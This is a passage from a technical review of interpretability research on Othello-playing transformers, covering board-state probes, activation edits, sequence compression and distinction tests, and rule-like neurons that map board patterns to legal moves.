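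Average accuracy over all squares is also a weak measure, because most squares are easy to classify. A better test would collect pairs of real positions that have the same move number, occupied squares and legal moves but differ in the colour of at least one disc, and score the probe only on the discs that differ. A guess based only on the shared information would be the same for both positions, so it would be right on exactly half of those discs. Accuracy above 50 per cent must therefore come from other information.

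### Why the last layer is a poor place to look

Finding the legal moves in a model's activations does not show that the model encodes little else. If the model predicts legal moves well, a linear probe is almost guaranteed to find them at the last layer, because the score of each move $a$ is a weighted sum of the entries in that layer's vector, $s_a = w_a \cdot x$. A probe for the legality of D3 can reuse the weights $w_{\text{D3}}$ and check whether the score passes a threshold. This can fail only if the general level of the scores drifts from position to position, which is possible because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. A successful legal-move probe at the last layer therefore only confirms that the model predicts legal moves.

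Earlier layers are more useful for telling the two representations apart. Nanda and colleagues applied the model's output weights to the vectors after each layer. The top-ranked move was illegal 21.5 per cent of the time after the first layer, 7.9 per cent after the fourth and 0.1 per cent after the last. These figures may understate what the early layers encode, because a layer could encode the legal moves in a form that the output weights don't decode.

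If the model computes the board as a stepping stone to the legal moves, the board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the output weights ranked all the legal moves above the illegal ones. Towards the end of games, the legal moves often came first. Requiring every square to be right makes the board look late, but the trend remained when they checked only the squares that make each legal move playable.

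Cao and colleagues also used linear probes at the fifth layer to separate legal from illegal moves. But their probes classify the move just played, so they don't show that this layer encodes which moves are legal next.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues point out that a probe may be able to recover several different descriptions of the state from a model's activations, but cannot show which of them the model uses. This limit applies even to a probe that beats every baseline at an early layer.

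### What an intervention can score

Li and colleagues edit the board by adjusting the vector in small steps until the probe reads the board they want, $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The edit is applied only at the latest move, starting at the fourth layer. It is repeated at every later layer because those layers also draw on information from before the edit. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that editing a single layer also had some effect.

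An edit is scored by comparing the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the model's top-ranked moves. Each illegal move on the model's list and each legal move missing from it counts as one error. Over 1,000 positions that can arise in play, the average was 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. Over 1,000 positions that cannot arise in play, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Because the two lists have the same length, any illegal move on the model's list means that a legal one is missing, so a wrong list has at least two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means that the model got the whole list right in at least 94 per cent of cases.

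A legal-move representation could produce some of this result, even though the result seems to rule it out. If a model encoded only the legal moves on the one-row board, a probe for square 2 could still do well by treating "X can play square 1" as a sign of an O on square 2. Editing the vector until the probe's output changed to X would then also erase the legal move, as the rules of the game predict, even though the model had no representation of the disc.

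Li and colleagues found evidence against this explanation. When they edited only the deepest layers, the probe's reading changed, but the model's predictions did not properly change to match. If the edit acted directly on the encoded legal moves, it should work at least as well near the output. Its failure there suggests that the model still has to compute the moves from the edited information and needs several layers to do so.

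A more basic limit of the scoring method is that it can't show whether the model uses an edited disc when the edit leaves the legal moves unchanged. On the one-row board P, changing square 4 from O to X gives R, but square 1 is still the only legal move. The model's top choice is therefore square 1, with no errors, whether it uses the edited disc or ignores it. The same is true of changing square 3 of P, which gives Q. On Q, however, changing square 5 from X to O makes square 6 legal as well as square 1. The score then shows whether the model responded, because square 6 should be among its top two choices.

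In real Othello, many discs can change colour without changing which moves are legal. Li and colleagues measured how much editing each square reduces the probability of a given move. When a move flips several discs in a line, only editing the disc next to the played square reduced the probability, because the move stays legal if one of the others already belongs to the player. A move that flips discs in several directions also stays legal if an edit blocks just one of them. Successful interventions are therefore good evidence that the model uses the disc colours that determine the current legal moves, but they don't show whether it represents the other colours, which distinguish a full-state representation from the alternatives.

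A longer experiment could test whether the model stores the disc on square 3. After editing P into Q, the researcher would let X play square 1 and check whether the model predicts that O will reply on square 6. If it does, the model must have stored the disc and read it later. If it doesn't, the result is hard to interpret, because the transformer can use earlier moves that the edit didn't change to work out the original board. No legal continuation helps with square 4, so distinguishing P from R takes a task other than predicting moves, such as those in the inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes a model on many tiny datasets and measures which positions it then treats alike.

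### Compression and distinction

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* sets the activations aside and tests which sequences of moves a model allows. Vafa and colleagues say that a model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above a threshold $\epsilon$, which they set at 0.01. Let $A(h)$ be the set of continuations that the rules allow after the history $h$, and $A_m(h)$ the set that the model accepts. The *boundary* between two histories is the set of shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not after the second:

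$$B(h,h') = \{\,c \in A(h)\setminus A(h') : \text{every shorter beginning of } c \text{ is in both sets}\,\}.$$

For histories leading to Q and P, in that order, the boundary has one member, in which X plays square 1 and O replies on square 6. For P and R it is empty. Replacing $A$ with $A_m$ gives the model's own boundary, $B_m$. Two scores compare the model with the rules:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (A_m(h)\setminus A_m(h'))|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap (A(h)\setminus A(h'))|}{|B_m|}.$$

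Recall is the share of true differences that the model respects, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are true.

*Sequence distinction* applies both scores to histories that lead to different states. *Sequence compression* uses two histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary between them is empty, so any difference in what the model accepts is an error. Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations from the model after one history and check whether it accepts them after the other. The pair scores 0 if there is any disagreement and 1 otherwise. Since 30 samples can miss a disagreement, the reported score is an upper bound.

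The Connect-4 model that ignores the board shows why both metrics are necessary. It gives each of the seven columns a probability of one in seven, well above the threshold, so it accepts every column after every history. Because it never distinguishes between two histories, it has a perfect compression score but zero distinction recall.

The length of the continuations matters as well. A model trained on random routes through Manhattan scored 100 per cent on compression when Vafa and colleagues compared only single next turns, but 50 per cent with full continuations. For the two versions of Othello-GPT, they report:

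| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-play model's scores are close to perfect, but the way the boards were sampled makes them less informative about P and Q than they look. For the distinction test, Vafa and colleagues drew pairs of different boards at the same move number from random games. Most of these pairs probably differ in their legal moves, so a single next move is enough to tell them apart. For the compression test, they needed boards that two of 1,000 random games had both reached, which in practice are opening positions. A harder distinction test would sample only pairs of different boards with the same legal moves.

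The championship model's scores may be sensitive to the choice of threshold. Strong players avoid many legal moves, so a model of their games may give such moves a probability near the 1 per cent threshold, where a tiny change can push one across. On the Manhattan routes, lowering the threshold $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.000001 raised the random-route model's compression score from 0.16 to 0.99 and reduced its distinction recall from 1.00 to 0.11.

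Vafa and colleagues ran a second experiment with the Othello models that doesn't depend on a threshold. They had each model play games using its top choices, but replaced some of those choices with random legal moves. When they replaced 10 per cent, the random-play model finished 97 per cent of games without an illegal move, and the championship model finished 5 per cent. The championship model's weakness is therefore real, although it may come partly from meeting positions that experts never reach. Adversarial move sequences, which researchers choose to provoke illegal moves, test chess models in a similar way.

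These tests examine only a model's outputs, so they can't locate a representation. A transformer that processes the whole game again after each move could pass the distinction test for P and Q without having stored the disc on square 3.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Legality of the top choice | The model usually follows the rules | Whether it encodes any more than one legal move requires |
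| Board probe, compared with a random network | Training put information about the board into the activations | Whether the legal moves alone would give that information away |
| Board probe, compared with a guess from legal moves, move number and occupied squares | A layer contains more of the board than those facts reveal | Whether the model uses the extra information |
| Legal-move readout at each layer | How early the legal moves become available, and whether the board comes first | At the last layer, anything beyond good next-move prediction |
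| Intervention scored by legal moves | The model uses the colours of discs that affect the current moves | Whether it represents discs that do not, such as those on squares 3 and 4 of P |
| Compression and distinction | Whether the model's choices respect the minimal state, including the difference between P and Q | Whether it distinguishes P from R, or where it keeps the information |
| Inductive bias probe | Which positions the model treats alike on new tasks, including P and R | Which information it used to predict moves |

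## How Othello models encode the board

Li and colleagues found that the top-ranked move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases for the network trained on random play, 5.17 per cent for the network trained on championship games and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

A network might reach such a low error rate by memorising games. To test this, researchers trained another copy on 20 million random games that excluded one of Black's four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The new network's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. Some boards from the missing quarter can also arise from other openings, but the move sequences can't, so memorised sequences don't explain the result.

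### The first probes

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe misclassified after each of the eight layers.

| Layer | Untrained, linear | Championship, linear | Random play, linear | Untrained, two-layer | Championship, two-layer | Random play, two-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
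| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

At its best, the two-layer probe gets about one square per board wrong on the random-play network and about six on the championship network.

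The linear probes did little better than guessing the colours. After $t$ moves, $t + 4$ of the 64 squares hold discs, which averages out at about 53 per cent of the board over a full game. A probe that knew which squares were occupied, but tossed a coin for each colour, would therefore get about 26.6 per cent of all squares wrong. The linear probe on the untrained network starts at almost exactly that figure, and the best one on a trained network only brings it down to 20.4. (The same count implies that always answering "empty" is wrong for 53 per cent of squares. Li and colleagues give that figure in their main text, although a footnote puts the error at 47 per cent.)

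They concluded that the network encodes the board, but not in a simple linear form.

### Mine and yours

Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that the problem was the labels. The network predicts moves for both players, and it encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). In the sample game, D4 holds a white disc after C4 and C3. Black is to move, so the disc is "yours". If Black plays E6, D4 stays white, but it is now White's turn, so the disc is "mine".

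A short calculation shows why this defeats a linear probe for black and white. Let $s$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is, and let $m$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours". A disc is black when $s$ and $m$ have the same sign. Suppose the network's vector contains both numbers, so that a linear probe can compute

$$w_1 s + w_2 m + b.$$

The result should be positive for the two black cases, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. These results add up to $2b$, so $b$ must be positive. But the result should be negative for the two white cases, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. These results also add up to $2b$, so $b$ must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. A two-layer probe can combine $s$ and $m$ in its extra layer, which probably explains why Li and colleagues' two-layer probes worked.

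With the new labels, the accuracy of linear probes on the random-play network rose from 90.9 per cent at the earliest point Nanda and colleagues tested to 99.6 per cent near the end, or about one wrong square in every four boards. The more complex two-layer probes reached at most 98.7 per cent with the old labels.

Black/white and mine/yours labels describe the same board, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. The mine/yours labels suit move prediction particularly well because legal moves depend on "mine", "yours" and "empty" in the same way for both players, so the network can use one set of computations for every turn.

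### Editing the board

In Li and colleagues' editing experiments, each edit changed one square and altered the set of legal moves by about two squares on average. The predicted moves matched the edited board almost perfectly, even on boards that can't arise in play. These impossible boards are the harder test because the network must apply what it has learned about legality to combinations of discs that no training game contained.

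Later layers could also undo an edit. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc's colour at the fifth layer, but a probe on the next layer decoded the original colour. The change persisted only after they repeated the edit at later layers. The network probably recovered the original colour from the unedited vectors at earlier moves.

Linear probes make editing much simpler. A linear probe has one direction in the residual stream for each possible content of each square. To turn D4 from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues add the "mine" direction for D4, $p$, to the vector at each layer:

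$$x' = x + \alpha p,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. They tested the method on 1,000 positions and also used it to erase discs that had already been played.

| Average errors in the predicted moves | No edit | Li and colleagues' method | Adding one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Emptying a square | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Success with a fixed direction is stronger evidence than the original edits, although the scores for changing a disc's owner are almost the same. Li and colleagues adjusted the vector step by step until a flexible probe gave the desired answer, and such a search might find a change that works for reasons unrelated to the board. Adding a fixed direction makes this much less likely. The edit did have to cover several layers to work, which fits with the network's tendency to restore the original disc.

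### How the network works out each square

The easiest thing to compute about a square is whether it is empty, because discs never leave the board in Othello. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy information about the moves played so far into the vector at the latest move. When a square has been played, the output of these heads points almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction for that square (the average cosine similarity is −0.86, where −1 is exactly opposite). This step raises a probe's accuracy at distinguishing empty and occupied squares from 76.8 to 98.9 per cent.

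Some heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's. Together they give the network information about who placed each disc. That would be enough to determine the board if discs never changed colour, but the network must also account for flips.

Nanda and colleagues also found a linear representation of which discs the latest move had flipped. Their probes identified these discs with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) that rose from 75 to 97 out of 100 across the layers. They then subtracted the "flipped" direction for one flipped disc from the model's internal vectors. The predicted moves mostly changed to match a board where that disc had not flipped, with an average of 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

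A program that updates a board after each move would need to know which discs the move flips. But the network can't make up to 60 updates in sequence, because information passes through only eight layers before each prediction. Nanda and colleagues describe the flip representation as unexpected and as a clue to the rest of the computation, which they did not work out.

### Smaller and larger networks

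A network can play mostly legal moves while encoding the board much less accurately. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained versions of Othello-GPT with one to eight layers and one or eight attention heads per layer. The smallest, with one layer and one head, chose a legal move about 95 per cent of the time, and the larger ones did so more than 99 per cent of the time.

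The accuracy of the mine/yours probes depended mainly on which layer was probed, and hardly at all on how many layers the network had. The first layer of a one-layer network encoded the board about as well as the first layer of an eight-layer one. Extra layers therefore seem to refine the board representation step by step. A network with four layers and one head gave similar results to the original network, so a good board representation doesn't require a large model.

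In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of up to about seven billion parameters on Othello games: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They asked each model for one move and then for two moves in a row, and counted illegal moves. The table gives the range of error rates across the seven models without prior training on ordinary text.

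| Training games | One move | Two moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random | 35.6–73.6% | 71.2–88.2% |
| 20,000 random | 23.7–37.8% | 63.1–77.1% |
| 200,000 random | 13.6–21.2% | 43.6–48.6% |
| 2 million random | 7.7–16.3% | 26.4–36.3% |
| About 24 million random | below 0.1% | 2.8–5.5% |
| About 113,000 championship | 3.6–5.7% | 21.9–28.1% |

Earlier training on ordinary text usually made the models worse at Othello, especially when they had few games to learn from.

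When trained on similar numbers of games, models of championship play make an illegal move their top choice less often than models of random play, at least when each is tested on its own kind of game. The original championship network's higher error rate is therefore probably due to its much smaller dataset rather than the style of play.

The two-move errors are harder to interpret. Playing two legal moves requires no strategy or planning, although Yuan and Søgaard connect the errors with both. A model with an error rate below 0.1 per cent for one move should have a rate below about 0.2 per cent for two, if it adds its first move to the record before predicting the second. Vafa and colleagues also found that the original random-play network could finish nearly every game without an illegal move. The two-move test must therefore differ from ordinary play in some way, and it reveals little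 about what the models store.

Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map between two models' final-layer vectors for the same games, rather than probing for individual squares. After mapping, the average cosine similarity was between 0.69 and 0.97, which they regard as stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier probes. That conclusion seems too strong. The models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games, and with random-play data such models still choose an illegal move about a quarter to a third of the time. Two models could also have similar final vectors because they predict similar moves. The study shows that more than one architecture can learn legal play from move lists, but it doesn't establish how much of the board each model encodes.

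### One move list, two boards

In ordinary Othello, a list of moves leads to only one board, which makes it hard to separate a model's representation of the board from its representation of the list. *MetaOthello* avoids this problem by training one network on both standard Othello and a variant called NoMidFlip. The variant has the same starting position and the same rule for legal moves, but a move flips only the two outermost discs in an enclosed line.

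On the one-row board P, `.OOOX.`, X plays square 1. In standard Othello, this flips all three O discs and leaves `XXXXX.`, so O has no reply. In NoMidFlip, the middle disc doesn't flip, which leaves `XXOXX.`, so O can play square 6. The move and the test for legality are the same in both games, so any difference in the legal moves must come from the boards.

The network saw 20 million random games of each kind, with nothing to mark which was which. Many move lists are legal in both games but lead to different boards, and *MetaOthello* calls these *ambiguous*. After an ambiguous history $h$, the best prediction is a weighted mixture of the legal moves in the two games:

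$$p(a \mid h) = \sum_g P(g \mid h)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[a \in L_g(h)]}{|L_g(h)|}.$$

Here $g$ is one of the games, $L_g(h)$ is its set of legal moves, and $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 when $a$ is in that set and 0 otherwise. The probability of each game, $P(g \mid h)$, depends on how many moves were legal in that game at each earlier turn, because a random player is less likely to choose a particular move when more moves are legal. To predict well, the network must estimate which game it is in and work out the legal moves on two boards.

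On a scale where uniform guessing scores 0 and the ideal prediction scores 1, the network scored 0.991 on standard games and 0.983 on NoMidFlip games.

Linear probes could recover the boards of both games, and the probe directions for the two games were very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. Editing one game's board with the other game's directions worked nearly as well as using its own. The directions differed for squares whose contents often conflict between the games, and by the last layer the frequency of these conflicts explained 95 per cent of the variation in how far the directions differed. The network thus seems to use a shared representation for both games except where their boards conflict.

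Probes for the NoMidFlip board could also read the conflicting squares after ambiguous histories. They were most accurate at the fifth layer, and became less accurate as play went on. From the fifth layer onwards, another probe could estimate the probability of each game with about 90 per cent accuracy. In the first four layers, it did no better than a probe that saw only the move list.

Pushing the fifth layer towards NoMidFlip made moves that fit that game more probable, but it hardly changed the NoMidFlip board that probes read, even on the conflicting squares. The network therefore seems to select between the games when it turns the boards into moves, without rewriting the boards.

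The researchers traced much of this choice to three components: the feed-forward block in layer 4, one attention head in layer 5, and the feed-forward block that follows it. The layer-4 block writes a strong signal for squares where the two boards differ and almost none for the others. To test the circuit, they measured how the network divided its probability between moves legal only in standard Othello and moves legal only in the other game. Standard Othello's share was initially 0.48, and steering all three components could raise it to 0.68 or reduce it to 0.01. Disabling the circuit reduced the total probability of legal moves only from 0.999 to 0.964, so a simple legality test would barely have detected its absence.

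In another pair of games, standard Othello and DelFlank, a second board is almost never useful. In DelFlank, players may place a disc next to any of their own, and enclosed discs disappear instead of flipping. These rules differ so much from standard Othello's that random DelFlank games soon become illegal in standard Othello. The researchers expect about 19,500 of 20 million such games to be ambiguous at move 5, about 19 at move 10 and at most one after move 12.

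On ambiguous histories, fifth-layer probes were about 99 per cent accurate for the standard board but only about 67 per cent accurate for the DelFlank board, so the network mostly encoded standard Othello by that layer. Steering the second layer towards DelFlank raised accuracy for the DelFlank board to 77 per cent. Steering the fifth layer had almost no effect on the predicted moves.

The same move list produces readable boards for two sets of rules, which is good evidence that the networks compute boards by applying the rules for flipping. The experiments also suggest that a network keeps a second board only if it helps often enough in training. But the researchers did not separate conflicting squares that affect the current legal moves from those that don't, so the result fits both the full-state and the stepping-stone answers. They also trained each network only once and always mixed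 the two games in equal parts.

### Random play, championship play and whole games

The two original networks differ much more on the sequence tests by Vafa and colleagues than in the legality of their top choices. The random-play network scored close to 1 on all three measures, and the championship network scored between 0 and 0.65. Both finished every game legally when they played their own top choices, but when random legal moves replaced 1 per cent of those choices, the championship network finished only 66 per cent of its games legally.

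Vafa and colleagues also tried a harsher version, which replaced moves with the legal move that the network ranked lowest. When 10 per cent of moves were replaced, the championship network finished 1 per cent of its games without an illegal move, and the random-play network finished 99 per cent. When half of the moves were replaced, the random-play network still finished 97 per cent.

To keep finding legal moves after so many detours, a network has to distinguish positions like P and Q many times in each game, either by storing the difference or by recomputing it from the move list. The random-play network's choices therefore follow the minimal state closely.

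The probe results for the championship network support the same conclusion. Its best two-layer probe misclassifies 9.4 per cent of squares. If nearly all of these errors are in the colours of discs, which cover about 53 per cent of the board, the probe gets roughly one disc in six wrong. A board representation with that many errors may be good enough for the positions that experts reach, where many legal moves are unlikely anyway, but not for the positions that detours create.

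### Which squares are readable, and which ones the network uses

By the middle layers of the random-play network, a probe can read almost every square, including the many whose discs don't affect any current move. If such discs covered a quarter of the board and the network kept no information about their colours, a probe guessing those colours at random would get 12.5 per cent of all squares wrong. The best linear probe gets 0.4 per cent wrong.

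The last layer, which feeds directly into the predicted moves, still encodes much more of the board than the set of legal moves. With mine/yours labels, probe accuracy falls only from 99.6 per cent at the layer before it to 99.5 per cent at the last layer. Li and colleagues' two-layer probes also did worse at the last layer, which could mean that the network discards the board once it has found the legal moves, but the drop with mine/yours labels is too small to support that explanation.

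Li and colleagues found that moderately sized probes were most accurate on squares that had been in their current state for a while, but not for too long. They suggest that the network takes time to encode a change and later starts to lose that information. Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy also drops near the end of the game. They suggest that simpler rules may identify the legal moves, so the network doesn't need a perfect board, or that the network may have trouble computing the board and use simpler rules instead.

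The network still uses the board in the second half of the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited 1,000 positions from that half, the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11.

Probes can read more discs than the networks have been shown to use. When Li and colleagues edited the networks' representation of each square in turn, the squares that made the top-ranked move legal strongly affected the random-play network's prediction, while almost all the others had little effect. The championship network's prediction also depended on many squares unrelated to legality, as expected if it predicts which moves are good.

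The random-play network loses no accuracy by ignoring the other discs, since they don't affect the legal moves. So for a disc like the one on square 4 of P, the experiments show only that a probe can read its colour, not that the network uses the colour.

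## How Othello models turn the board into legal moves

A move in Othello outflanks discs when a straight line runs from the empty square being played, through one or more opposing discs, to one of the player's own. Across all directions and run lengths, there are 960 such patterns for the 60 playable squares, or 16 per square on average. Each pattern is an AND of several conditions, and a move is legal if any pattern for its square is present, so legality is an OR of ANDs. A single weighted sum of board features can't compute this, so a network that starts from the board needs its feed-forward neurons for this step.

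The one-row boards P, Q and R fit three different patterns for square 1, because the run of O discs next to it has length three in P, one in Q and two in R. If a network has a separate neuron for each pattern, the three boards activate different neurons. But all three neurons raise the score of square 1, so the difference between the boards no longer affects the prediction.

### From three squares to one move

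A neuron in a feed-forward block has a vector of input weights, $w_{\text{in}}$, and a vector of output weights, $w_{\text{out}}$. It adds the following to the residual stream $x$:

$$w_{\text{out}} \cdot \text{GELU}(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x),$$

where GELU is a function that stays near zero for negative inputs and roughly returns positive ones. Comparing $w_{\text{in}}$ with the directions of a board probe shows which squares activate the neuron. Comparing $w_{\text{out}}$ with the network's final map shows which moves it makes more or less likely.

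In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda used the first comparison to describe a neuron in the sixth of the original network's eight layers. It responds when C1 is empty, D2 holds an opposing disc and E3 holds one of the player's own, which makes C1 legal along a diagonal. Across 50 games, the positions that activated it most strongly all had those two discs. The board directions accounted for 64 per cent of its input weights. However, Nanda noted that the neuron's direct effect on the move scores seemed inconsistent with this interpretation.

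*othello gpt 0* (Wong, 2025) gives a clearer example, from a smaller network trained on two million random six-by-six games. The network's top choice was illegal in 0.03 per cent of cases. One neuron in the sixth layer responds when F2 is empty, F3 is "theirs" and F4 is "mine", and the neuron's output weights raise the score of F2.

The model can therefore predict F2 as follows. Attention in the first layer marks F2 as empty because no earlier move was played there. Over the next few layers, the vector comes to encode who owns the discs on F3 and F4. The neuron combines these three features and adds F2's output direction to the vector, and the final map turns that into a higher probability for F2.

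### A collection of local rules

In 2024, a group of researchers searched the original network for such neurons and found 610 that each identified one or more patterns for a single move almost perfectly across 60,000 positions (F1 above 0.99). Neurons of this kind in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75.2 per cent of all patterns. The true coverage may be higher, because the group's total of 1,036 patterns matches a count over all 64 squares. That count includes 76 patterns for the four centre squares, which are never empty.

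Switching off these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 per cent on average and hardly changed the others. In the last layer, switching off the pattern neurons instead raised the move's probability by 15 per cent on average, so these neurons normally make legal moves less likely. The researchers linked this to the training data, in which every legal move is equally likely. A move that is legal along three lines may be boosted three times, and the last layer would then have to even out the scores.

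They also found local rules in the earlier layers, which work out the board state. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes a second-layer neuron that follows one such rule. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network's reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because the opponent has just played A4 and may have flipped discs along that line. If the move flipped discs only along another line, later layers have to correct the mistake. The 2024 group's best guess was that the whole network is a collection of independent rules of thumb, though they could not rule out that it also uses a more compact algorithm.

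A list of local patterns can find legal moves as accurately as a general algorithm, since a program that checked all 960 patterns on a correct board would never make a mistake. But the rules for working out the board are only usually right, so errors are more likely to begin there.

A student project from 2025 gives mild evidence against the local-rule account of the board. It found that attention heads copy the colour of each disc from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to those that flipped the disc. A simplified version of this mechanism matched the colours read from the output of the real attention layers 82 per cent of the time. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* cites the project as an example of computation that does not follow local rules.

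The project also tested whether individual neurons carry out the flips. For each move, it kept only the neurons that matched the relevant flipping rules and set every other neuron to its average activity. The kept neurons reproduced the network's flips no better than having no active neurons, except in later layers, where many neurons matched and so stayed active. The test covered only one family of rules, and the code had been checked thoroughly on only one example. The test concerned flipped discs, so it isn't evidence against the neurons that recognise legal moves.

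### Fitting decision trees to neurons

Finding rule-like neurons by hand risks picking the few that are easy to describe. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* automates the search by fitting a decision tree to every neuron, using 6,000 games. Each tree predicts how active its neuron will be through a series of yes-or-no questions about the content of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped, with at most four questions for each prediction.

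In the sixth layer, a tree explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity ($R^2 > 0.7$) for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or 45 per cent. Well-explained neurons were most common in the sixth and seventh layers. Limiting each tree to four questions probably excludes some rule-like neurons. For example, the pattern for square 1 on board P covers five squares, too many for a tree of this size to check.

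The researchers then replaced the well-explained neurons in several layers at once with the outputs of their trees, leaving out the last layer, which the trees did not explain well. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activity, accuracy fell sharply, most of all in the sixth and seventh layers. Because the trees receive the true board as input, these results are good evidence that the neurons mainly pass on simple facts about the position.

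The researchers also ran a finer test of whether a neuron contributes to one particular pattern. For each square, they chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees responded to the first pattern, then compared positions where only the first pattern was present with positions where only the second was.

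| Effect on the move's probability | All 60 squares: first pattern | All 60 squares: second pattern | 48 outer squares: first pattern | 48 outer squares: second pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall, in percentage points | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

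The paper's abstract describes the effect as roughly five to ten times stronger for the targeted pattern. That ratio holds only for the outer squares and the two strictest thresholds, while the average fall in probability is about twice as large. Even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of cases, so other neurons, or mechanisms that the trees don't capture, must also support it.

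A simple legality score would have missed most of this damage. On the outer squares, accuracy for the targeted pattern fell only from 99.995 to 99.8 per cent, because a weakened legal move usually still outranks the illegal ones. In one example, D1's score dropped from 8.6 to 4.0, but the illegal moves scored only about 2.2.

### Sparse features on a six-by-six board

One neuron can respond to several unrelated patterns, which limits how well any rule can describe it. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) tried to separate these patterns in a six-layer network for six-by-six Othello. The thesis replaces each feed-forward block with a *transcoder*, a wider network trained to reproduce the block's output using only a few of its 8,192 features at a time. It then fits decision trees to the features. Each tree is at most ten questions deep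 and can use any of about 700 properties of the game.

For 58.1 per cent of the features in the first layer, decision trees predicted almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99) when the feature was active. In the last layer, they did so for 1.8 per cent. For features from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, the share also fell, from 35.8 to 6.8 per cent. Typical early features encode facts such as "nobody has played on this square yet". Zhang concludes that later layers hold complex, distributed representations that simple rules can't describe.

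This seems to conflict with the decision-tree study of the larger network, where the later layers had the most rule-like neurons. Part of the difference comes from the threshold. With a looser threshold of 0.90, Zhang's figures fall from 85 per cent in the first layer to 49 per cent in the fourth, then rise to 71 per cent in the last. Most of the trees counted in the last layer's figure are too deep for a person to follow.

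If late features stand for legal moves, we would also expect deep trees. On a six-by-six board, about ten patterns can make a playable square legal. A feature meaning "this move is legal" would combine all of them, so a tree would need many branches to describe it in terms of discs. Zhang's 700 properties include summaries of how many moves are legal and where they are, but a tree may not be able to recover the legality of a particular square from them. Readability could therefore drop because late features represent moves instead of discs, rather than because they lack simple rules.

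Zhang also edited features during play. In one position, Zhang switched off nine fifth-layer features that encode an opposing disc on a certain square. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02 to 7.37 per cent, while switching off an unrelated feature had no such effect. The combined probability of two moves that would be illegal without the disc should have fallen almost to zero, but it fell only from 25.7 to 21.8 per cent. The features clearly contribute to the prediction, but they are not the network's only source of information about that disc. All six of Zhang's interventions used the same game, so they don't show how often such edits work.

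### When a move looks like its usual board

The final map's directions for moves can overlap with a board probe's directions for squares. Wong found that the output direction for F2 overlaps with the probe directions for "F2 is empty", "E3 is theirs" and "D4 is mine", which together form a diagonal that would make F2 legal. The output direction for A1 likewise overlaps with those for an empty A1, an opposing disc on B2 and the player's own disc on C3. Wong points out that A1 is often legal when the board probe's reading matches this pattern, but the two aren't equivalent, since A1 can also be legal along an edge.

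A short calculation shows what the overlap does. Let $w$ be the output direction for F2 and $d$ the probe direction for "E3 is theirs". If the vector contains the board feature with strength $c$, the feature changes the score of F2 by

$$c\,(w \cdot d).$$

If a neuron adds $w$ to the vector with strength $b$, it changes the probe's score for "E3 is theirs" by

$$b\,(w \cdot d).$$

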